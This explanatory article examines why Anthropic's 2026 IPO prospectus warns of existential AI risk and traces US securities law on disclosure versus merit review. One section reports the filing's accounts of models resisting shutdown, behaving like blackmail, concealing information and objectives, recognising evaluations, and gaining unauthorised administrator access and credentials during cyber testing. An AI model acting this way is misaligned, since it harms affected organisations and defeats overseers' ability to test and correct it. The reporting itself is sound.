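# Why Anthropic's warning of existential risk appears as a disclosure to investors

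## The warning in Anthropic's prospectus and the question it raised

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law requires a company that does this to tell buyers what could go wrong with their investment. Many of the risks Anthropic listed were ordinary, such as losing key staff, failing to secure enough computing power, or losing a large customer. But it also warned that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without "appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and companies do not usually mention one when they sell shares.

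The sentence appears in the "Risk Factors" section, which starts on page 26 of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees share sales in the United States.

### The wording

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the sentence in full. Anthropic wrote it as a report of concerns, not as a prediction, and not quite in its own voice. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people inside the company and to outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The condition about safeguards follows, then the warning itself, then a list of circumstances that would make matters worse: people might misuse the systems or turn them into weapons, copies might spread, or operators might let them run with a high degree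 of autonomy. The sentence is about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", whoever builds them, and does not mention Claude or any other model now on sale.

Most of this was lost as the news spread. TechSpot had already shortened the warning in its September headline, *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). ABC News quoted the whole sentence, but only after opening with a line about what Anthropic's "products" could do. Online, people wrongly described the warning as an admission by the company that its product may end humanity. Anthropic reported a concern about a class of systems, and it tied the danger to a failure of safeguards.

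Still, limiting the warning to "sufficiently advanced AI systems" offers little reassurance, because such systems are roughly what Anthropic is trying to build. It is one of the few companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic also wrote that its protections against misuse and misbehaviour "are incomplete", that people have already got round them, and that they may not work as intended. People at the company speak more bluntly elsewhere. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Readers who gathered from the headlines that Amodei thinks AI might destroy humanity were therefore right about his view, although the prospectus doesn't state it.

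### The filing and its timetable

Anthropic was founded in 2021. NHPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) describes its model Claude as one of the most popular AI models on the market. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

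An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can trade them on a stock exchange. Before the sale, the company must file a registration statement with the SEC on Form S-1. The main part of this statement is the prospectus, which goes to investors and describes the company, its finances and its risks. A risk factor is a passage in the prospectus that describes a risk to the investment and how it could hurt the company or its shares. The company and its lawyers, not the SEC, write these passages. No one may sell shares in the offering until the registration statement takes legal effect, which lawyers call effectiveness.

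On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, which gave it the option of going public after the SEC finished its review. The SEC's staff could read the draft, but it was not yet public. By September people in finance were guessing at its contents. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and on 10 September Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation.

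Less than three weeks later, on 28 September, Reuters reported on a draft of the prospectus that its journalists had seen. The Straits Times carried the story as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The draft already contained the phrase about catastrophic or existential risks, in the same words that Anthropic later made public, so the phrase was not added late or in response to press coverage of the autumn's filing.

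Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. It announced that it planned to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange under the symbol "ANT" but had not yet settled the price or the number of shares (Anthropic, 2026). A first amendment followed on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that such amendments usually either answer comments from the SEC's staff or update the accounts. This one updated the accounts with third-quarter results and added some new text on AI safety. The risk factors now began on page 27 of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one page later than before.

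Trading began on 19 November (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026), 24 days after the full risk section became available to investors. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The previous record was the $75 billion that Elon Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

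### Ninety-three pages of risk

Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 out of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. Other reporters' counts differ by a few pages, depending on what they treat as the body of the document. The risk section had grown since the draft, in which Reuters found roughly 80 pages on risk and 48 on the business itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's filing.

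Length is poor evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. The same comparison gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and much of Anthropic's total covers matters such as cloud-computing contracts, its dispute with the Pentagon, and local opposition to data centres. The sentence about humanity is about sixty words long, but its presence sets the filing apart. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in its risk factors, while Reuters, more cautiously, wrote that few companies, if any, had issued a warning that suggested human extinction.

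The other warnings about AI are more specific, and some describe things that have already happened. Anthropic disclosed in the draft that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, tried to resist shutdown and attempted to "conceal or manipulate information". Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or had tried to evade oversight. If that finding is right, the incidents are evidence that a model can do real damage while carrying out an assigned task,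 without pursuing goals of its own.

Several of the risk factors, however, bear on whether Anthropic could tell the difference. Models may notice that they are under evaluation, which the company called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Some capabilities also emerge unexpectedly during training, and the company might learn of them only after release, from a serious accident. Nolan also cites a passage in which Anthropic wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match its own intentions "may decline as a result". Since Claude now writes much of the company's code and does a growing share of its research, including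 safety research, a model with bad aims could undermine the work meant to catch it.

In October, Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that model capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. As AI takes over more of the research, progress could run "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In its November amendment a week later, the company described this acceleration as a nearer prospect. According to Rijo, Anthropic wrote in the new safety text that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules. This means AI might soon speed up Anthropic's research enough to trigger extra precautions.

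The risk factors also cover misuse of the models. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons, and that it expects the same of future models. It also mentioned cyberattacks that criminals have already carried out with AI, and authoritarian governments' use of AI for surveillance.

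The prospectus ties even the largest harms back to the company. Anthropic warned that if safety measures fall behind, the consequences could include accidents, intervention by regulators, and damage to its reputation and business. It warned that an accident at another frontier AI company could hurt it too, through a public backlash and sweeping new rules. It also said that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. These concerns read strangely beside a sentence about the fate of humanity, but Anthropic wrote its risk factors for people deciding whether to buy shares, and the prospectus includes dangers because of how they might affect those people as investors.

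### The question from Singapore

Two commentators in Singapore, Bai Shipan and Shi Jianzheng (2026), found this hard to accept. They discussed the warning in *Anthropic上市* ("Anthropic goes public"), published in the Chinese-language newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* on 5 November, between the public filing and the first day of trading. They included the warning's condition and remarked that the cruder version circulating online was even more frightening. Their Chinese is a little stronger than the original, because they translate "existential" as 毁灭性, which is closer to "devastating". They asked why investors should, in the end, have to judge for themselves a matter that bears on human survival.

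The American system is based on full disclosure, so when the SEC registers an offering, it mainly checks whether the company has disclosed what the rules require. It does not approve or vouch for the company's value as an investment or its capacity to make a profit. Once the disclosure meets the requirements, the registration statement takes effect and the offering goes ahead. This process is called a disclosure review, as distinct from a merit review, in which a regulator judges whether an offering is sound or fair enough to be sold at all.

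The cover of the prospectus supports them. It states that no regulatory body, including the SEC, has "approved or disapproved of these securities" or ruled on whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. Claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. The SEC's review therefore does not guarantee even the disclosure itself. The process did not require any official to judge whether advanced AI might endanger humanity, and Anthropic's listing is not evidence that any official did.

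To readers of the cover page, this account of the SEC's role seems hard to fault, but it answers only part of the question.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "As an account of the SEC's role this is hard to fault, but it answers only part of the question."]

It explains why one agency does not judge the danger, but leaves open whether another body should. Investors also do not decide quite what the question supposes. Someone who reads the warning and does not invest may have avoided a bad investment, but Anthropic continues to train models, and that person still shares any risk to humanity with everyone else. Much therefore depends on whether investors can judge such a risk, and on whether anyone else has the power to act on it.

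Views differ widely on giving investors such a warning. To a lawyer, it is both a duty and a legal protection, since a company must tell investors about the serious dangers it knows of and is harder to sue once it has. Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research who spoke to Ortutay, sees this openness as a strength of American markets because it lets people decide knowing the risks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) says instead that public investors may find it hard to judge the technology's promise and peril. Some would say that an offering with such a warning should never have gone ahead, which raises the question of whether the SEC could lawfully have stopped it. The American scholar Cal Newport, whom Bai and Shi cite, regards such warnings from technology companies as a form of doomsday marketing.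 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, has nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Another view is that the prospectus is the wrong place to look for protection, because governments are responsible for dealing with a danger to everyone, whatever shareholders think of it.

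## How US law came to review disclosure and not merit

The SEC has a limited role in Anthropic's offering because of a choice Congress made in 1933. By then, US states had reviewed the merits of securities offerings for more than twenty years, and the first draft of the federal law would have copied some of that practice. Congress instead required companies to disclose more and left buyers to judge the merits.

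### The choice of 1933

Kansas passed the best-known of the early state securities laws in 1911. Its bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, had campaigned against travelling salesmen who sold farmers shares in worthless mines and oil wells. People called such laws "blue sky" laws, supposedly because the promoters would have sold plots of blue sky if they could. A company needed the commissioner's permission to sell shares in Kansas, and the commissioner could refuse if its terms seemed unfair to investors or its business did not promise them a fair return. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1917, and by 1933 every state except Nevada had one, though many gave officials less discretion than Kansas did.

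Promoters easily got round these state laws. They could sell by post from outside the state, and many states exempted whole classes of securities or employed too few people to check the rest. In 1933 a committee of the House of Representatives reported that half of the $50 billion in new securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. This was a strong argument for a federal law, but Congress still had to decide what kind. If state officials had failed because their reach was too limited, Congress could have given a federal official the same power to refuse permission to sell a security.

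Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, had already made the case for disclosure in *Other People's Money* (1914). Securities lawyers still quote his line "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants". He proposed only that bankers tell investors how much commission they took on a sale of shares, and he expected excessive commissions to shrink once buyers could see them. He did not think the law should try to stop investors from making bad bargains. He compared his proposal with the federal food law, which made producers disclose ingredients but did not guarantee quality or price.

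The comparison with food fits Anthropic's warning poorly. People who read a food label usually eat the food or buy it for their household, but a danger to humanity also threatens people who have never read a prospectus.

President Franklin Roosevelt took up Brandeis's idea in a message to Congress on 29 March 1933. He wrote that the federal government "cannot and should not" do anything that people might take as a guarantee that new securities were sound, but that it should insist on full publicity, so that sellers hid nothing important from the public. He wanted to add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that the buyer must beware.

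Huston Thompson, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, drafted the first bill, which went further than the message. It would have let the commission revoke a company's registration if it found the business unsound. Sam Rayburn, whose House committee handled the bill, turned to three other lawyers, James Landis, Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, who wrote a new version modelled on British company law and left out that power. Roosevelt signed the Securities Act on 27 May 1933, and the Federal Trade Commission administered it until Congress created the SEC a year later. Because the drafters removed a soundness test that was in the first bill, the absence of federal merit review was almost certainly deliberate.

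There were good reasons to drop official approval. It would have lent the government's name to every share on sale, and buyers who lost money could have blamed the government. It would also have given officials in Washington a say over which industries could raise capital. But the disclosure model had critics from the start. William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC, complained in 1934 that the investors most in need of guidance would get little from a registration statement, because they could not follow it or cared only about a quick profit. Bai and Shi's question about who should judge the danger of AI is partly a new version of his complaint.

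### From draft to first trade

Companies now often begin an offering by submitting a confidential draft to the SEC. Congress created this route in 2012 for "emerging growth companies", which have annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, and the SEC later opened it to all companies. Anthropic did not tick the emerging-growth box on the cover of its filing, so its draft of 1 June relied on the SEC's extension. Confidentiality lets a company deal with the SEC staff's criticisms before competitors and reporters read the document, and drop the plan without embarrassment.

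The draft goes to the Division of Corporation Finance, the part of the SEC that reviews companies' filings. According to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019), the staff may review a whole filing, only the accounts, or only particular issues. A company's first public offering normally gets a full review. LawCast's *Responding to SEC Comments* (2016), a guide by securities lawyers, describes offices of about 25 to 35 professionals, mainly accountants and lawyers. Each office covers certain industries, and more than one person reads each filing, according to the guide. The reviewers' training lets them tell whether a risk factor is vague or contradicts the accounts, but gives them no special competence to judge whether an AI model might escape human control.

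The staff send their questions and requests in comment letters. They may ask for background information, for a change to the text, or for something extra in a later filing. The company replies to each comment in writing, and either amends the document or argues that no change is necessary. If it disagrees, it can take the matter up to the Division's director. This can go on for several rounds. When a filing is bad enough, the staff don't start. The SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018) explains that they then put off the review until the company has fixed the problems. (EDGAR is the SEC's public database of filings.)

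A company must next publicly file its registration statement and every earlier confidential draft at least 15 days before its roadshow, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) by AllMind, a firm that sells financial research tools. The roadshow is the series of meetings at which the company presents the offering to large investors. Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO* reported that Anthropic set a price range on 10 November, exactly 15 days after its public filing, and expected to raise around $61 billion. Because the drafts become public, readers can compare them and trace how the wording of a risk factor changed over the months of review.

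Once the staff have no more comments, the company and its underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, ask the SEC to let the registration statement take effect at a particular time, which lawyers call acceleration. The SEC declared Anthropic's registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share the same day. The company sold about 956 million shares, and existing shareholders sold nearly 24 million more. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that the underwriters had used their full option to buy another 147 million. That brought the total to about $93.5 billion. The figure usually given for the offering, $81.3 billion, leaves out the option.

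SEC rules let a company leave the share price out of its registration statement when the statement takes effect and add it later in the final prospectus. Anthropic's price was above the range it had given investors and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The SEC's staff did not have to consider whether that price was fair, which would have been one of the main questions for a merit regulator.

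### What the SEC can refuse

A registration statement can take effect without the SEC's approval. Section 8(a) of the Securities Act, titled *Taking effect of registration statements and amendments thereto* in the U.S. Code, makes a statement effective on the twentieth day after filing, or earlier if the Commission allows. If the Commission does nothing, the company may sell its shares on that day. Each amendment normally restarts the twenty-day period.

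Few companies want to use this right, because twenty days is a long wait in a moving market and going ahead with the staff's questions unanswered is risky. Instead, a company can put a "delaying amendment" on the cover, a standard paragraph that keeps postponing the effective date until the SEC accelerates it. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Reverses Prohibition on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*, a law firm's note, says that the "vast majority" of companies do this, and Anthropic did too. Counted from Anthropic's price range of 10 November, the twenty days would have ended on 30 November. By accelerating, the staff shortened the wait by about twelve days and let the company choose the timing.

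Acceleration is also where the SEC has most discretion. Under section 8(a) it must consider how much information the public has and how easily people can understand the securities, but also "the public interest and the protection of investors". That last phrase is broad, and the staff have used it for more than disclosure. For years they held up offerings by companies whose governing documents required shareholders to take securities claims to arbitration instead of court. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle dropped such a clause from its planned offering after the staff objected. The law firm Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* calls the practice "long-standing and opaque" and notes that the SEC never made it formal policy. The Commission ended the practice in September 2025, when its *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements* announced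 that arbitration clauses would no longer affect acceleration decisions and that the staff would look at the adequacy of disclosure.

The old practice is evidence that the staff could put pressure on a company over the substance of an offering, even though no rule gave them that power. Disclosure review and merit review were therefore less separate than textbooks suggest. But a refusal to accelerate is a weak veto, because the company can delete its delaying amendment and wait out the twenty days. Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs* describes companies doing this during a government shutdown, when the SEC had too few people at work to process requests. The staff warned companies with unanswered comments to make the necessary changes first, but did not forbid them to go ahead without doing so.

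The Commission needs a formal order to stop a company that is determined to go ahead, and section 8 provides for two kinds. A refusal order, under section 8(b), prevents a registration statement from taking effect. The Commission may issue one if the statement is incomplete or inaccurate on its face in some material respect. Information is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The Commission must notify the company within ten days of the filing, which makes this order awkward to use because problems often emerge later.

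Under section 8(d), the Commission can issue a stop order, which suspends a registration statement that has already taken effect. It can begin the procedure at any time, but to issue the order it must find that the document contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits a material fact that the law requires or that readers need in order not to be misled. The company must have the opportunity for a hearing within fifteen days of receiving notice. Under neighbouring subsections, the Commission can demand papers and question people under oath while it decides, and it can also issue a stop order if the company obstructs the inquiry. The company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

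Apart from obstruction, every ground concerns the text of the registration statement, and so does the remedy. When the company has amended the document as the stop order requires, the Commission "shall so declare", which leaves it no discretion, and the order lapses. If a company describes a dangerous business fully and accurately, the SEC has no ground to act under either provision.

Anthropic's statement that advanced AI may threaten humanity therefore could not justify a stop order unless it was false or misleading, for instance by understating what the company knew. A frontier AI company that believed in the danger but did not disclose it would be in a worse legal position. Those who wanted the SEC to block the offering had to get around these limits or argue for a broader reading of the "public interest" wording than the SEC now uses.

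One further change made the process harder to interrupt. The Commission delegates acceleration to its staff, and until September 2025 any single commissioner could automatically suspend the staff's decision by voting to review it. An outsider with a legal grievance could do the same by giving notice of a petition. The Commission abolished the automatic suspension for decisions on effectiveness in an amendment to the SEC's *Commission's Rules of Practice* (2025). It reasoned that banks begin selling shares as soon as a registration statement takes effect, and that a sudden halt would hurt companies and buyers. The full Commission now decides case by case whether to suspend, considering how likely it is that the disclosure was inadequate and whether the possible harm justifies the disruption. A lone commissioner worried about Anthropic's offering could still have asked for a review, but could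 not have stopped the sale in the meantime.

### Effective does not mean approved

Congress foresaw that promoters would present registration as a government seal of approval. Under Section 23 of the Act, titled *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code, neither an effective registration statement nor the absence of a stop order counts as a finding by the Commission that the statement is "true and accurate on its face". Neither means that the Commission has "passed upon the merits" of the shares.

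The notice on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus reflects this principle. Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the contents of filings, requires one on the cover of every prospectus. The SEC also says its staff's review is "not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate", and that the company and the others who prepare the filing are responsible for that.

In law, a registration statement takes effect because time has passed or because the SEC has accelerated it. Neither event is a finding that the disclosure is adequate, so the usual summary, that the SEC approves the disclosure and not the investment, is wrong about the disclosure. Bai and Shi put it more carefully, but they too described a process in which the statement takes effect once the disclosure meets the requirements. The SEC's staff test the document by asking questions, and they stop when they have no more to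 ask. If they miss something, the company is no less responsible for it.

### What became of merit review

When Congress chose disclosure in 1933, it left the state laws in place. For decades, a company that sold shares across the country had to satisfy the SEC on disclosure and, in many states, local officials on merit. Many states exempted shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, but young companies usually traded elsewhere.

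When Apple first sold shares in December 1980, Massachusetts barred the offering to its residents as too risky. The price was $22 a share, about ninety times the company's earnings per share in its last financial year. The shares closed at $29 on the first day, and buyers in other states who held them for decades made many times their money.

Opponents of merit review have told this story ever since, but one case can't show whether the officials were usually wrong. Ninety times earnings is a steep price for a young company, and many others that sold at such prices have failed. A fair test would count the losses that state officials prevented as well as the gains they blocked, but the companies that would have caused those losses have been forgotten.

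Massachusetts officials judged whether the offering was a fair deal for the people buying it. They considered the price, how little insiders had paid for their own shares, what the underwriters were charging, and sometimes whether the voting rights were lopsided. An official applying such standards to Anthropic would have found plenty to question. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's report of a $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, though most of it came from changes in the estimated value of notes and other financial contracts. Officials can't apply a price-to-earnings test to a company without earnings. The founders also hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

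None of these objections concerns human extinction. Under merit review as the states practised it, officials would have considered whether buyers were paying too much for a company they could not control. They would have needed a different mandate and different expertise to judge whether the company's work was safe for everybody else. People who regret that American law has no merit review tend to overlook this limit when they assume that officials would have caught the danger in Anthropic's warning.

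Congress ended most of what remained of state merit review in 1996 with the National Securities Markets Improvement Act (NSMIA). The act created a class of "covered securities", which includes shares listed on the main national exchanges. The law firm Taft's summary, *SEC Proposes New Rules on Public Company Registration and Reporting*, explains that states may not require companies to register these securities or qualify them for sale. States can still prosecute fraud and collect notices and fees. Because Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, no state could have barred the sale of its shares the way Massachusetts barred the sale of Apple's.

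On 19 May 2026, the SEC proposed ending the last of state merit review for registered offerings. It would extend the federal exemption from state review, which already covers listed shares, to all securities sold in those offerings. The law firm Venable's *SEC Proposes Registered Offering Reform* (2026) supports the change as "an overdue rationalization", arguing that state-by-state review adds delay and cost to offerings that already carry federal disclosure duties and legal liability. The change would mostly affect unlisted products and make no difference to Anthropic's listed shares.

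Other parts of the May package could affect Anthropic more. At present, a newly public company generally has to wait a year before it can use Form S-3, a shorter registration statement that relies on reports the company has already filed. Under the proposal, it could use Form S-3 immediately if its reports were up to date. After a year, listed companies of any size could also use automatic registration, as large companies already can. Automatic registration takes effect on filing, before any staff review. According to Venable, the SEC acknowledges that its staff generally do not review the documents setting out the terms of each later sale under such a registration. The months of questions before November may therefore be the closest examination that Anthropic's warnings get before a sale of its shares. Afterwards, a 2002 law requires the staff to review each reporting company at least once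 every three years.

The package would also reverse the default in section 8(a) filings. A registration statement would be delayed unless the company wrote on the cover that it should take effect on the twentieth day. The change is mostly administrative, since companies occasionally forget to include the standard delaying paragraph and their registration takes effect by accident. The public comment period closed on 27 July, and the SEC had not adopted the proposals by the end of October.

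Meanwhile, the Commission is trying to reduce what public companies must tell investors. According to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Overhaul of Securities Offering and Public Company Reporting Frameworks*, a second proposal from May would give every company outside the largest category the lighter reporting duties that now apply to small and newly public ones. Smaller companies may already leave risk factors out of their annual reports, so the scope of the new category could affect which companies must include them. In September the SEC proposed to abolish the federal rule that makes companies circulate shareholders' proposals, as Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* reported. On 13 November, five days before Anthropic's registration took effect, it proposed to let companies disclose less about executives' pay. Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal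 To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures* describes this as an effort to reduce the burden on companies.

Supporters say lighter rules will bring more companies to the public markets, where they have to disclose far more than private companies do. If so, investors could know more overall. But the case for doing without merit review has always been that buyers get full information instead, and that case weakens if each public company discloses less.

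### What the staff could have asked about the warning

The staff had from June to November to question Anthropic about its draft. They could have asked many questions about how it described the danger, but they could not have asked it to prove that its models were safe, or to stop training new ones, as a condition of selling shares. LawCast's guide says that the staff may request more risk factors and clearer disclosure about the merits of a transaction, but may not assess those merits.

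The warning opens with "Concerns have been raised", and Mowshowitz objected to the passive voice. A reviewer who had never thought about AI safety could make much the same point about the drafting by asking who raised the concerns and whether the company's management shares them. The question would have some force, given Amodei's public estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. SEC staff do compare filings with what executives say elsewhere. They could have asked why the document omits a view that the chief executive states in public, though Anthropic might have answered that a personal estimate is not a finding of the company.

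Reviewers might also have asked whether the listed dangers were still hypothetical. A company that warns that something "could" happen, when it has already happened, may mislead its readers. Anthropic did describe real incidents, including the models that got into other organisations' systems, but a reviewer could have wanted them closer to the general warning so that readers saw the connection. Reviewers also commonly ask companies to cut reassuring language from risk factors. Here they might have asked how far the condition about "appropriate safeguards" softened the warning, when the company says elsewhere that its own safeguards are incomplete.

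SEC rules discourage risk factors that would apply to any company, and a sentence about "sufficiently advanced AI systems" in general comes close to that. The staff could also have told Anthropic in a comment to explain how the danger affected its own business or to move the sentence to a section for general risks.

The public does not yet know whether the staff asked any of this. The phrase about catastrophic or existential risks was already in the September draft, and no comment in the last month before publication changed it. The staff may have prompted the new safety text in the November amendment, or Anthropic may just have been updating the document.

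The comment letters should help, but as of 5 December they are not due. The SEC has published such correspondence since 2005, and it waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect. Counting from 18 November and leaving out Thanksgiving, the earliest date is 17 December 2026. Companies can ask the SEC to keep parts of their replies confidential, and Anthropic may have done so where its answers dealt with security. The letters will also record only what particular staff members thought about one filing. An SEC notice on earlier releases describes them as staff positions that do not express the Commission's official views. The staff were checking only whether the filing was clear enough for investors, so if the letters contain no question about existential risk, the staff most likely found that passage clear enough.

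## The view that the warning is a legal duty and a legal defence

A securities lawyer would say that Anthropic included the warning simply because the law makes a company tell buyers what could go wrong, as Direct Message News put it in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

The fuller argument starts from the fact that senior people at Anthropic had said in public that advanced AI might end in catastrophe. That belief could matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares, so the company had to disclose it. If it had kept quiet and the shares had collapsed after an AI disaster, buyers could have sued over the silence without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. With the warning in the prospectus, they would have a much weaker case. Directors would have had the same legal advice, and the same reason to take it, whether they were terrified of AI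 or privately thought the danger was nonsense. If this is right, the sentence about humanity is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

### A rule about harm to the company

The duty comes from Item 105 of Regulation S-K, which requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a "speculative or risky" investment. Each risk needs its own subheading, specific enough to tell the reader what the risk is, and a concise explanation of how it affects the company or the shares. If the discussion runs past 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the prospectus. In 2020, the SEC added the summary requirement and narrowed the rule's wording from the "most significant" factors to the "material" ones, hoping that companies would cut the padding. Anthropic's risk section is still about six times as long as the 15-page threshold.

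Because a company must explain how each risk affects it, many of Anthropic's sentences begin with a danger to society and end with a danger to the business. Ortutay quotes the company's warning that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, the likely results include "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", which "could adversely affect our business". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) highlights a passage about flaws in today's models that might pass into later ones and compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate". People who fear an AI catastrophe often describe it starting this way, but the loss Anthropic named was to its own "ability to deploy" its most advanced models.

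The historian Jill Lepore (2026) notes in *Anthropic上市与天堂的货币化* ("Anthropic's listing and the monetisation of paradise", the Chinese version of her essay) that Anthropic treats public worry about the dangers of AI as a risk to its reputation and brand. The worry could harm the company even if it were groundless.

State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), a news article from early September, predicted that the lawyers would recast the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. Most of the risk section does this, but one sentence refers explicitly to "existential risks to humanity", which the article did not predict.

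Item 105 governs only the risk factors, and Anthropic wrote differently elsewhere. On page 186, well after the risk section ends, it warned that misaligned AI systems, whose aims depart from what people intended, "could corrupt institutional decision-making" or do large-scale harm that their operators cannot see. In the lines that Carpenter quotes from that page, the company did not say how this would hurt its own business. The contrast is good evidence that the warnings in the risk section end with harm to the business more because of the rule than because of any coldness on Anthropic's part.

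The same rule leaves some harms out. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research project with Oxfam. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned deskilling, the loss of ability in people who come to depend on a machine. He gives the example of a Polish doctor whose skills declined this way. The doctor and the patients bear that loss, and Item 105 gives a company no reason to report it unless it leads to a lawsuit or a lost customer. Some of his other examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that flagged innocent people, involve systems that Anthropic did not build, so the prospectus is not at fault for omitting them. But he is right that a list of risks to shareholders differs from a list of harms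 to the public.

### Which dangers are material

Anthropic had a duty to mention catastrophe only if the danger was material. The definition comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a Supreme Court case about the document a company sent its shareholders before they voted on selling its business. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must be one that would have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of information available. The Court rejected a looser test, which counted a fact as material if a shareholder *might* find it important. Marshall feared that managers who could be held liable for minor omissions would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

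The *TSC* test is hard to apply to an event that may never happen, a problem the Court addressed in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then announced one. Shareholders who had sold after the denials, at prices below the merger price, sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the two sides have agreed on the main terms. The Court rejected that rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole. A merger can end a small company's independent existence, so it may be material even when it is unlikely.

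The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that an AI disaster makes Anthropic worthless. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, so:

expected loss = probability × size of loss = 0.01 × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion

That is about 83 cents on each $83 share, and nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17.0 billion according to Rijo. A reasonable investor would want to know about an expected loss of this size, and a 1% chance is far below the 10% to 25% that Amodei has given for AI destroying humanity. The court's test is less exact than this arithmetic, since judges weigh probability and magnitude without multiplying them and have never named a sum at which a risk becomes material. But under any version of the test, a company cannot ignore a danger merely because it is improbable.

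The example gives the same $15 billion figure whether the disaster bankrupts one company or kills everyone on Earth, because it counts only what shareholders would lose on these shares. The 1% is an assumption, since there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a rate. Human extinction would also make every other investment worthless, so the danger gives a buyer little reason to prefer another company's shares or a government bond.

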